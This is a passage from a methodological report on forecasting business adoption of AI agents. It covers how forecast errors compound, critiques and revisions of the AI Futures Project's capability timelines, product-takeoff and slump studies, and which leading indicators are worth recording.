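With the values above, the exponent is 2.8, so cumulative production rises 6.9-fold when F doubles. Without the feedback it would only double. The feedback also multiplies any log error in F by 2.8 when it carries through to cumulative production.

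The size of the feedback depends on how much of the fall in cost comes from production. If experience explains only half of the fall, as in the wartime data, the slope is −0.16 and the 10% increase grows to 15% instead of 28%. If the fall depends only on time, the increase stays at 10%. If b times η reaches 1, the sum has no finite value and the model predicts explosive growth. Someone forecasting agent adoption can easily reach this point by accident, because the apparent slope for agents may be as steep as −1.

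Explosive growth in the model suggests that the slope is partly spurious or that demand needs a ceiling. If the central forecast for agents uses a time trend, the feedback belongs in a separate scenario.

### How the errors add up

Taking the logarithm of total spending on agents turns the product of adopters, tasks per adopter and cost per task into a sum, so the log errors add up too. If the three errors have standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, the variance of the total error is:

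σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2(c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃)

Each c is the covariance of two errors, which equals their correlation times both standard deviations. Suppose the log error of each of the three trends has a standard deviation of 0.4, about what the single-trend formula gives for solar panels five years ahead with ten yearly changes. Each variance is then 0.4² = 0.16. If the correlations are 0.5, each covariance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the total variance is 3 × 0.16 + 2 × (3 × 0.08) = 0.96. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this, 0.98, so a 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.98 = 1.92 either way in logs, which is a factor of e^1.92 = 6.8.

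| Trends in the product | Variance | Log error | 95% range, factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.16 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Three, correlation −0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 2.6 |
| Three, independent | 0.48 | 0.69 | 3.9 |
| Three, correlation 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 6.8 |
| Three, correlation 1 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 10.5 |

Assuming the errors are independent is risky when the trends have a common cause. Better models could raise both the number of adopters and how much work each one hands over to agents, so a forecaster who underestimates how much the models will improve will underestimate both.

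Negative correlation between errors narrows the range. It arises when the forecaster knows the total but not its parts. If a vendor publishes its revenue, an estimate with too many customers must have too little spending per customer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, applies this reasoning to AI research. If progress has sped up, someone who doubts that AI's labour was responsible should conclude that progress has become easier for some other reason. Fitting a chain of estimates to a known total won't show which one is wrong, but it can keep them from all being far too high or far too low.

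The elasticity multiplies any error in the cost forecast. If the cost forecast has a log error of 0.4 and the elasticity is 2, the forecast of tasks has an error of 0.8, and its 95% range widens from a factor of 2.2 to 4.8. The effect on spending is smaller. If a task costs 10% less than forecast, firms buy about 20% more tasks, so the spending forecast is only about 10% too low. With an elasticity of 1, the errors in cost and number of tasks cancel, and the cost forecast hardly matters for spending.

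The elasticity is uncertain too, and this matters most when prices change a lot. After a tenfold fall in price, an elasticity of 1 implies ten times as many tasks, while 1.5 implies 32 times as many.

Adoption needs a different scale because a share can't exceed 100%. A forecast of 60% with a log error of 0.4 would have a 95% range that reaches 131%. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, avoids this. At 60%, the odds are 1.5 and the logit is 0.41. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.4 gives −0.38 and 1.19, which convert back to 41% and 77%. If the ceiling is below 100%, the forecaster replaces the odds with the ratio of current to future adopters and adds the uncertainty about the ceiling separately.

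### Errors that all point the same way

A wide forecast range doesn't help much if its centre is wrong, and one common cause of a wrong centre is picking trends because they are steep. Suppose ten measures of agent use all grow at the same true rate, but each estimated rate has a standard error of 0.2 log units a year. The steepest estimate will be about 0.31 a year too high on average, which makes a three-year forecast too high by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying three trends picked this way would give a forecast too high by a factor of about 16. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing the measures before looking at their growth rates.

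Using the median for every step can also make the forecast too low for a company planning for average demand. If the log errors are normally distributed, multiplying the medians gives the correct median of the product, but the average is higher. With a variance of 0.96 on the log scale, it is 62% higher.

When steps happen one after another, adding their median durations underestimates the median total. Suppose an agent has to pass five stages before a hospital can use it unsupervised, each with a median of one year and a log error of 0.8. The median total is a little over six years, rather than the five years you get by adding the medians, because one long delay can add several years but no stage can take less than zero time.

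A forecast that requires several conditions at once is less likely to come true than it sounds. If adoption needs cheap agents, reliable agents, permissive regulators, willing staff and enough chips, and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster, acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says a detailed scenario can be worth writing even if it is unlikely. Planners can be misled if they treat the scenario's date as a median.

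Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast too pessimistic. If one cause, such as the quality of the next generation of models, decides all five conditions, the chance that all five hold could be as high as 80%. Adoption may also go ahead without one of the conditions if there is a workaround. For example, a firm short of chips might be able to use a smaller model. If each failed condition has a 50% chance of such a workaround, each step succeeds 90% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time.

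Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews his 2025 essay, whose forecast depended on four methods of improving AI all continuing to work through 2028. All four were still working in October 2026, with two years of the forecast left to run. If each method had an independent 80% chance of lasting through 2028, the chance of all four doing so would be 41%. Independence was probably a poor assumption, because the same companies fund all four.

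Todd also found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Caution about long chains can therefore also bias a forecast if the forecaster only ever lowers the probability or delays the date.

An older chained forecast erred in the same direction. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report estimated how much computing human-level AI would need, partly from comparisons with the brain, and when someone could afford it. Davidson's 2023 version added AI's contribution to its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers even 2043 late, although Cotra's unusual estimates of the computing required have held up well. Those estimates were the most speculative link in the chain, so a forecaster who checked only them would have missed the problem.

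### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then becomes superintelligent. Its models forecast capability rather than adoption, but they combine trends similarly, and the group has published its revisions.

One of the original models started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The horizon doubled in 4.5 months, and the model calculated when it would be long enough for a "superhuman coder". Lifland set the required horizon at ten years, and another forecaster set it at a month and a half. In one version, which was given about 40% of the probability, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

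titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) shows how much that 10% mattered. The doubling times form a series, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on, which adds up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever the starting value and the requirement. With 5% instead of 10%, it would take 90 months. Yet the simulations varied many less important inputs and kept the 10% fixed.

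The critique also draws six curves that arguably fit the data, which had only 11 points. Their dates for a superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. titotal doesn't claim that the six are equally likely, but a range based on a single type of curve leaves out the uncertainty about which type is right. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 and said they would correct several mistakes, but they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model allowed the 10% to vary.

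The dates then moved repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, the group had a simpler method, which starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an "automated coder" required an uplift of 20. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25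 doublings or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the date. A requirement of 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings it forward to November 2027. An uplift of 1.2 today, the top of the range in a study by METR, delays it to May 2029, although METR thought its own figures were too low.

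The group's full forecasts, which included further adjustments by judgement, were much wider:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo gained some confidence because methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. But one person chose the inputs for all three methods, which also used the same projection of AI capability. If three estimates each have a log error of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the error only to 0.37, compared with 0.23 if they were independent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that existing views could have influenced the choice of inputs.

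### What changed in November 2026

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

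All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the others expected it later.

The group also kept only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. The date was later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because that implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

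These dates are more precise than the measurement behind them. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Attributing 80% of the logarithm of the acceleration to AI gives a factor of 1.7 if the total is 2, and factors from 1.2 to 2.4 across METR's range. A filter that accepts the whole range would give a smaller update than one centred on 1.7.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the 80%. Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing for experiments, and doubling the growth rate of that computing could alone speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls in which reported uplift reached 12. Even an uplift of 7 would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which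 would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this comparison. Its survey asked what researchers would give up to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli has a stronger objection to the next step in the argument, where the forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report measured AI research, so it provides little evidence of how quickly better AI researchers would produce AI that excels in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

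Other evidence points to slower progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's. The ordinary errors in the table of three trends are too small to explain these gaps. Much of the difference probably arises because the benchmarks use tidy tasks, while the companies measured performance on messy projects.

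Progress can therefore look ahead of the scenario or far behind it, depending on which link the forecaster checks. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. The speed-up of 1.7, however, was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the shift towards earlier dates but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%. This disagreement is a reason to keep several paths for an adoption ceiling that depends on capability.

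If a forecaster doesn't know the direction of a model's mistakes, widening the range at both ends is safer than moving its centre. In August, Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, and recalled that doing so with the previous model had worked out well. The November estimate then suggested an error in the other direction. Halstead lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which also delays the forecast.

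### Whether to split a forecast into parts

The closest available test of a chained forecast against a direct one compares experience curves, which predict cost from production, with time trends, which extrapolate cost directly. The experience curves forecast almost no better, even when given the true future production. Lafond and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Magee and others in which costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

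This evidence is about costs, and nobody has yet run a comparable test for agent adoption. If a direct forecast of spending has a log error of 0.6, the error formula gives a slightly smaller total error, 0.52, for a forecast split into three parts with independent errors of 0.3 each. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the total error rises to 0.73. Splitting helps only when the forecaster knows the parts much better than the total or when the parts' errors offset each other.

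Splitting a forecast also lets someone change one of its parts. A regulator can't use a direct trend in spending to estimate what would happen if agents needed human approval for payments. But a forecaster with a record of total spending should extrapolate that as well. If the direct forecast lies far outside the chain's range, the forecaster should recheck the assumptions.

### A recipe for simulating the forecast

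A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, and the spread of the results is the forecast range. This method can handle shares, thresholds and feedback, for which adding variances is only an approximation.

1. Write the target as a formula, such as adopters × tasks per adopter, and check that every input refers to the same population and date.
2. For each run, draw the uncertain assumptions first: the kind of curve, the ceiling, and whether cost depends on time or production. Keep them the same throughout the run.
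3. Draw costs and quantities on a log scale and shares on the logit scale. Give every important input a range, including any yearly change in a growth rate.
4. Draw the error in each growth rate once per run, then add a new shock each year. An error of 0.1 a year grows to 0.5 after five years if it persists, but only to 0.22 if the simulation draws it afresh each time.
5. Give related inputs a common error. For a positive correlation ρ, an input's error is σ × (√ρ × z + √(1 − ρ) × e), where z is a random draw shared by all inputs, e is the input's own draw, and both have a standard deviation of 1.
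6. Step through the years in order. Cost determines how many firms would save money and how much work they hand over, adoption moves towards that ceiling, and the work done then lowers next year's cost if the run includes feedback.
7. Give less weight to runs that don't match current data, allowing for the error in those data.
8. After about 10,000 runs, report the median and the 95% range of the final result. Then fix one input at a time to see how much the range narrows.

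A rough hand calculation helps catch mistakes in the code. Suppose adoption is 40% now and the median forecast for three years from now is 60%, with an error of 0.4 on the logit scale. The cost per claim falls from $11 to $4.84, with a log error of 0.4. The elasticity of tasks per adopter is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and other influences on depth of use add a log error of 0.4.

Adoption then rises 1.5-fold and tasks per adopter 2.3-fold, so the total amount of work rises 3.4-fold. If the errors are independent, the total log error is about 0.65, and the 95% range runs from a slight fall to a twelvefold rise, a factor of 3.6 either side of the central estimate. If instead firms adopt faster when agents turn out cheaper than expected, and the errors in cost and adoption have a correlation of 0.5, that factor grows to 3.9.

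In the independent case, the adoption share contributes only about 6% of the variance. Cost and the other influences on depth contribute 38% each, and the elasticity contributes 18%. A forecaster with these numbers would learn more by recording how much work current customers give their agents than by running another survey of how many firms have one.

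## Signals that have come before a rise in adoption

A leading indicator is a measure that tends to move before adoption does, so forecasters can use it to revise their forecasts before adoption surveys show any change. To be useful, it has to move early enough for someone to act on it. It should move before most takeoffs (hits) and seldom when no takeoff follows (false alarms). It also has to work on products that researchers didn't use to find it, because anyone who searches through enough measures will find one that happened to rise at the right time.

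A signal that comes before every takeoff can also produce many false alarms, which are easy to overlook. Suppose 100 new products go on sale and 30 take off. New suppliers rush into the market before each of the 30 takeoffs, but they also rush in for 35 of the 70 products that fail. A forecaster who sees a rush of suppliers should therefore expect a takeoff in only 30 of 65 cases, or 46%.

### Predicting takeoff with a hazard model

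Most research on takeoff uses hazard models, which estimate the chance that an event will happen this year if it hasn't happened yet. A common form is:

chance of takeoff in year t = h₀(t) × e^(βz)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance of takeoff for a product that has been on sale for t years, z is a signal such as the price cut so far, and β measures how strongly the signal changes that chance. If the baseline is 10% every year and the price never changes, the chance that the product still hasn't taken off drops below 50% in year 7, so the model predicts takeoff in that year. If price cuts multiply the yearly chance of takeoff by 1.5 each year, it rises to 15% in year 2, 22.5% in year 3 and 34% in year 4. The chance of no takeoff by the end of year 4 is then 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.775 × 0.66, or 39%, so the prediction moves to year 4.

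Golder and Tellis fitted a model of this kind to 31 household durables in *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997). According to the marketing course notes *Take-off Disruption*, diffusion researchers had often studied 11 of these products, 10 were more recent, and Golder and Tellis added the other 10 during peer review. Price and market penetration were most strongly linked to takeoff. The 16 products launched after the Second World War took off at an average of 63% of their launch price, and many products in the sample took off near $1,000, $500 or $100.

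The model's average error was 1.2 years when it predicted takeoff one year ahead and 1.9 years when it predicted from launch. Golder and Tellis consider this a great improvement on assuming six years for every recent product. But if a one-year warning is off by 1.2 years on average, a manager still can't tell whether to expand the factory now or wait. Penetration is also a flawed signal because it counts past sales and may partly reflect the takeoff itself. Golder and Tellis acknowledge a similar problem with all their main variables, which may both affect sales and be affected by them.

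Tellis, Stremersch and Yin (2003) studied 137 products in 16 European countries, using a takeoff threshold that depended on market penetration, and again found an average of about six years from launch to takeoff. But the average was 18 years for the American products launched before the Second World War. *Global Takeoff of New Products*, which covers 16 products in 31 countries, found that the time to takeoff was still getting shorter and that countries were becoming more alike. Earlier takeoffs also helped to explain later ones, which gives forecasters a signal they can observe directly. For agents, the nearest equivalent may be a takeoff in one industry followed by takeoffs in others.

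### Price or the entry of new firms

In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002), Agarwal and Bayus used data on 30 consumer and industrial innovations from the previous 150 years to dispute the view that falling prices cause takeoff and are therefore the signal to watch. In their hazard model, the entry of new firms explained the timing of takeoff better than any other factor, including price. The number of competing firms rose before sales did in all 30 markets, from sewing machines to CD players, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*. Sales of turbojet engines grew even though their price was rising.

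Agarwal and Bayus suggest that new firms can bring shops, advertising and infrastructure as well as improve the product. They also suggest that a large company's arrival may convince hesitant buyers that the product will stay on the market.

Sales of personal computers took off in 1982, when they rose 291% to over three million units. In the preceding eight years, prices had fallen by about 20% a year and the number of makers had grown to as many as 93. Either signal would have given warning of the takeoff, but the two are hard to separate because each could have caused the other.

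Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, in *Creating Growth in New Markets* (2007), therefore modelled price and entry together, using the same 30 markets. They used one equation to explain entry by the price trend, the growth in patents and the cost of research, and another to explain the price trend by entry, the share of large firms and the cost of research. To separate the effect of prices on entry from the effect of entry on prices, they replaced the actual price trend in the entry equation, and actual entry in the price equation, with values predicted from outside factors. They found that new firms pushed prices down, and that rapidly falling prices discouraged further firms from entering.

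Faster price cuts can delay takeoff by discouraging new firms from entering the market. At average research costs, the estimates imply that if prices fall ten percentage points a year faster, the response from buyers multiplies the yearly chance of takeoff by about 1.2, but the discouraging effect on new firms multiplies it by about 0.5. Together, these effects cut the chance by roughly 40%. This result is shaky because the uncertainty in the direct effect of price is larger than the estimate itself.

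The study's measure of entry has a more basic problem. It divides the number of new firms each year by the total number of competitors, then averages this share over the years before takeoff. Suppose one firm enters every year and none leaves. The share is 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. If the market takes off after two years, the average is 75%, but if it takes off after 20 years, the average is 18%. Entry was identical in both markets, yet the measure would make it seem that high entry brings early takeoff. Some of the strong statistical link between the two must come from this arithmetic. The finding that the number of firms rose before takeoff in all 30 markets doesn't have this flaw, so it is the better reason to watch entry.

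Bayus and colleagues also looked for an experience curve. They found no relationship between prices and sales volume before takeoff, but prices fell as cumulative sales grew after takeoff. A forecaster who fits an experience curve to a product that hasn't taken off may therefore mistake competition between new suppliers for learning.

### The missing failures

The main weakness of all these studies is that they sampled only products that eventually succeeded. They therefore can't show how often the signals that came before takeoffs also appeared when no takeoff followed.

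Bayus and colleagues reply that their sample includes products that looked like failures for a long time. Vacuum cleaners, launched in 1911, would still have looked like a failure in 1925, but their sales took off 23 years after launch. Bayus and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction for biased samples, and their conclusions didn't change. However, the correction only compared successful products with each other, grouped by whether their takeoffs were early or late, or large or small, so it provides no evidence about products that never took off.

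Bayus and colleagues counted firms mainly from old volumes of the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, a trade directory. A researcher could probably get better evidence by searching the same volumes for products that attracted many makers and then disappeared. Until someone does this, the 46% in the invented example at the start of this section could be too low or far too high.

### The slump that often follows takeoff

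Sales can still fall after takeoff. Golder and Tellis (2004), in *Growing, Growing, Gone*, found that across 30 product categories, sales typically grew by 45% a year for eight years, then fell by 15% and stayed below their earlier peak for five years. The fall began when about 34% of the population had the product, roughly half the eventual share. Bigger jumps at takeoff tended to be followed by bigger falls.

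Marketing researchers call such a slump and recovery a "saddle", after its shape on a graph. The largest study of saddles, *Getting a Grip on the Saddle* by Chandrasekaran and Tellis, tracked ten products in 19 countries, mostly from 1950 to 2008. It counted a saddle when sales fell for at least two years in a row, to at least 10% below the peak.

| | Information and entertainment products | Kitchen and laundry products | All |
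|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a slump after takeoff | 88% | 99% | 95% (148 of 156 cases) |
| Years from takeoff to the slump | 6.7 | 10.3 | about 9 |
| Penetration when it began | 26% | 33% | 31% |
| Fall in sales in the first year | 17% | 10% | not given |
| Years until sales passed the old peak | 6.6 | 8.5 | 8 |

At their lowest point, sales were on average 29% below the peak. The averages for recovery cover only the 120 cases in which sales recovered during the study. Sales of DVD players had recovered in only one of the ten countries where they slumped.

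The 95% figure depends on a loose definition of a saddle. If a saddle has to be at least 20% deep and end in a recovery, only 46% of the cases qualify. An earlier American study by Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) found saddles in up to half of 32 consumer electronics products. It is safer to put the chance of a serious slump at about half than at 95%.

One proposed cause of slumps is a "chasm" between enthusiasts, who buy first, and mainstream buyers, who don't trust the enthusiasts' recommendations. For information and entertainment products, Chandrasekaran and Tellis found that slumps tended to start at similar levels of penetration in different countries. This fits the chasm theory, though it doesn't directly show that the two groups ignored each other. Recessions had no clear effect on slumps in these products but made slumps more likely for kitchen and laundry products.

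In both groups, slumps were more likely when companies were filing many important patents, perhaps because buyers were waiting for a better version. But for information and entertainment products, recoveries were also more likely then, so a burst of important patents is a poor signal by itself.

Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested their model on four recent products by leaving each one out in turn and predicting when its slump would start. The average error was 2.4 years. Like the takeoff studies, the test included only cases in which the event happened, so it can't measure how often the model predicts a slump that never comes.

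A saddle in agent adoption would look different depending on the data. These studies track sales, while an adoption survey counts current users. If 1,000 firms adopt agents in the peak year before a slump and 710 in its worst year, the number of users still grows, but more slowly. The surveyed share would fall only if firms also gave up agents they already had. Subscription revenue might fall sooner, because existing customers can cut back without cancelling.

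Agents' prices are falling rapidly, which may make a slowdown somewhat less likely. *Growing, Growing, Gone* linked steeper price cuts to a lower chance of a slowdown. Buyers also have less reason to wait for the next version if the vendor will update the agent they already have.

### Firms' own plans

The Census Bureau's survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so forecasters can compare those expectations with the use firms report six months later. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) makes this comparison for 2023 to 2026. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, expectations were within two percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Firms at first overestimated growth, then briefly underestimated it, and have recently been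 close.

An error of two percentage points is large when few firms use AI. TechInformed reported that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Starting from 3.7%, the share would have reached roughly 4.7% at the expected rate, but it reached roughly 4.2%. The error was only half a percentage point, but firms had expected nearly twice as much growth as occurred.

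A forecast that simply repeated the latest figure would often have done about as well. Under the old wording of the question, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, an average of 1.6 points every six months. Such a forecast would therefore also have been within two points on average.

Firms' plans to use AI were more useful for forecasting when growth changed pace. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, found that expected use started to climb in August 2024 while actual use stayed on its previous trend. Actual use began to rise faster about five months later, at the beginning of 2025. Plans were also close to later use after the Bureau broadened the question in November 2025. In the fourth quarter, more than 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of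 2026. A forecast that repeated November's 17.3% would have been about four points too low.

Since then, firms have probably underestimated their future AI use again. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026 expected to use AI within six months. Six months after the last of those surveys, 25.0% were using it, at least two percentage points more than firms had expected in May.

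Highfill and Samuels describe the overall pattern as a learning curve, in which firms get better at judging how they will use AI. That is plausible, but the survey question also changed, and managers may find it easier to predict whether they will use AI for anything than whether they will use it to produce goods or services. Highfill and Samuels say they need a longer series to confirm the trend.

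Firms' adoption plans can be an unreliable guide to growth in a single industry. In November 2025, firms in manufacturing, wholesale trade and education expected adoption to rise by five to six points, compared with about three points in finance and professional services. The standard errors were between one and three points, so much of that difference could be noise. Firms in finance and professional services turned out to have underestimated their growth in adoption.

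Firms' plans are also a poor guide to what AI will do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons that early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with later data on their industries. In industries where firms had wanted to automate labour, for example, labour's contribution to output growth did not decline by a statistically significant amount relative to other industries.

### Rating the signals for agents

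The table rates eight signals. "Tested" means someone has compared the signal with later adoption of AI. "Plausible" means the signal has come before takeoff in other products, or autonomous use can't start without it. "Untested" means the case for the signal rests mostly on argument.

| Signal | Rating | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plans | Tested for AI in general, not for agents | Share of firms that expect to use agents within six months |
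| Entry of suppliers | Plausible | Number of vendors selling agents for a given job, and how many leave |
| Price | Plausible, but disputed | Full cost of a finished task, including checking |
| Takeoff elsewhere | Plausible | Use in industries that resemble those already using agents |
| Permission to act without approval | Plausible | Share of firms that allow it now, separate from plans |
| Repeat purchase | Untested | Share of last year's customers still paying |
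| Job postings | Untested | Advertisements for people to install or supervise agents |
| Insurance and standards | Untested | Price of cover for agents' mistakes, and use of common technical rules |

Of these signals, stated plans have the best record, but the Census Bureau doesn't ask about agents separately. Stated plans also give only six months' warning, which is enough time to adjust a training budget but not to build a data centre or write a regulation.

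**Price** is hard to use in the form Golder and Tellis found. The price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year, so it drops to 63% of any starting level within about two to four months. Nearly every agent product would pass that mark almost at once, whether or not it later succeeded. The full cost of a finished task is a more promising signal, because much of it is the cost of human checking, which falls more slowly.

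The number of **suppliers** may also be a weaker signal for agents than it was for washing machines. Many vendors build on models from the same few laboratories, so 50 new products may not add much variety. Customers can also build their own products. In the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. A count of vendors would miss agents that firms build this way. However, Bayus and colleagues estimated that a larger share of big firms shortened the time to takeoff more than growth in patents did, and some of the world's largest companies already sell agents.

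Firms have to give agents permission before the agents can work unsupervised, so this signal should come first almost by definition. The closest available measure comes from the VentureBeat surveys that Plumb reported. The share of firms that either allow unreviewed changes or are preparing to fell between July and August 2026, which could mean that firms postponed their plans or that they withdrew permission from agents already at work. Plumb notes that companies kept investing in tools to evaluate agents' reliability, which fits postponement somewhat better.

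**Repeat purchase** would help to separate lasting adoption from curiosity. The number of firms paying for an agent could rise from 100 to 130 in a year because 5 leave and 35 join, or because 45 leave and 75 join. In the second case, nearly half of the existing customers have left, and growth will stop when the vendor runs out of new firms to sign up. Payment records could show directly how many customers stay. Gartner projects that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, as Blake reports, but that is also a forecast, so it can't serve as a measurement.

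**Job postings** could rise before adoption does if firms hire people before they install agents. They could also be a poor signal, since a firm that buys a finished agent may not hire anyone, and better agents may need fewer specialists to set them up. Gupta and Kumar estimated a growth rate from advertisements mentioning AI that was far below the rate in the Census readings. A simple test would be whether industries with more such advertisements report more AI use six months later.

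The evidence that **standards** come before a rise in adoption is partly from CD players. MIT Sloan Management Review credits their rapid growth to manufacturers agreeing on technical standards, which persuaded music producers to publish in one format. Buyers may also delay buying while rival standards compete. But one successful product is weak evidence, and a standard can appear because a product is already popular. Insurance could matter most where mistakes are rare but very expensive. A hospital may prefer a known yearly premium to a small chance of a ruinous claim, even if the premium costs more on average.

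These signals can share a cause, as the trends in a chained forecast can, so a lower cost, new suppliers and an increase in planned adoption in the same month shouldn't count as three independent signs that adoption will rise.

### Whether agents have taken off

The usual surveys show that agents are past takeoff at large organizations. In 2026, 40% of these organizations were scaling agents, while durable goods had reached an average of only 1.7% of their market at takeoff. Takeoff may have happened in the second quarter of 2025, when the share of large US companies deploying agents tripled in KPMG's survey. The survey's results swung in later quarters, so the date is less certain than takeoff itself.

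Coding agents have also taken off. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about two in ten organizations were scaling them, with the share rising to 31% among larger organizations. The picture is less clear for smaller organizations, where the adoption rate for agents of all kinds is 22%, which is far above the usual takeoff level but hasn't grown.

About 25% of American firms use AI of any kind. If only one in ten of those used agents, 2.5% of all firms would be using them, which is higher than the average share for durables at takeoff. This makes it likely that takeoff has happened but doesn't prove it, because individual durables took off at widely different shares.

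Revenue also suggests that the slow early period is over for AI as a business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports the figure from the company's filing to go public, but it covers the whole company and doesn't show how much came from agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 but expects it to pick up in the fourth. One slower quarter doesn't meet Chandrasekaran and Tellis's definition of a saddle, which requires two years of falling sales.

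Many organizations that have deployed agents don't yet use them widely. In a survey by the services company Genpact, 79% of respondents reported having agents in production, but only 20% said their organizations used them broadly and consistently across functions (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026). A forecaster who used the first figure would think adoption was nearly complete, while the second leaves room for a fivefold increase.

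Agents have probably not reached takeoff by the strictest measure, the share of all work they complete without human approval. There is no direct count of this share, but people still supervise most business use of AI. Software could be an exception, because automated tests can replace some human checking. In fields without such tests, such as medicine or law, the number of firms using agents may rise years before the amount of unsupervised work does.

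## Scoring forecasts against simple rivals and outcomes

Judging an adoption forecast takes two comparisons, one with what happened and one with what a much simpler rule would have predicted. A miss of three percentage points may be excellent or useless, depending on how far off the simpler rule was. A forecaster can make both comparisons before publishing by running the method on past data, and a reader can make them again when the forecast date arrives.

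### How to run a rolling hindcast

A rolling hindcast repeats the same forecast from many past dates:

1. Cut the series at an early date and hide everything after it.
2. Fit the model to the remaining data. Choose the ceiling and every other setting from those data too.
3. Forecast a fixed distance ahead, such as 12 weeks, and state a range.
4. Uncover the outcome and record the error.
5. Move the cut forward by one reading and repeat until the data run out.
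6. Average the errors separately for each distance, because they grow as the forecast reaches further ahead.

Lafond and colleagues fit their cost models to a short, fixed-length window, which leaves more of the series for testing. They note that fitting more than one parameter to such short series often makes forecasts worse.

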